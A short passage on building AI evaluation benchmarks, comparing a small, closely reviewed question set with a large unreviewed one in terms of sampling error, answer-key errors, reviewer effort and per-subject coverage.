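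The alternative is a smaller set that people have read closely. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. On 3,000 sound questions, its score has a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points from sampling error. On 30,000 questions, that margin is only ±0.45 points, but if 3% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches them, its score is 2.4 points too low. The smaller set then gives the better estimate. Having two reviewers check each of 3,000 exam questions would take 500 hours, more than the 324 hours in the plan for the large set, but would leave only a handful of errors if the reviewers don't tend to miss the same ones.

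Larson and Leach also favour a smaller reviewed set as a successor to RVL-CDIP, as long as the test part is large enough to tell models apart. The larger set is better for comparing subjects. If 3,000 questions were spread over the 148 subjects of the Taiwanese exams, each subject would have about 20, and a score of 80% on 20 questions has a margin of error of roughly 18 points.

A builder can also publish both and label each item to show whether a person has read it. The reviewed items should be drawn at random from the whole set, so that their error rate before correction also estimates the rate in the unread items. If the reviewers find 90 bad items among the 3,000, about 3% of the remaining 27,000 are probably bad too, or roughly 650 to 980 items, plus whatever the reviewers missed.
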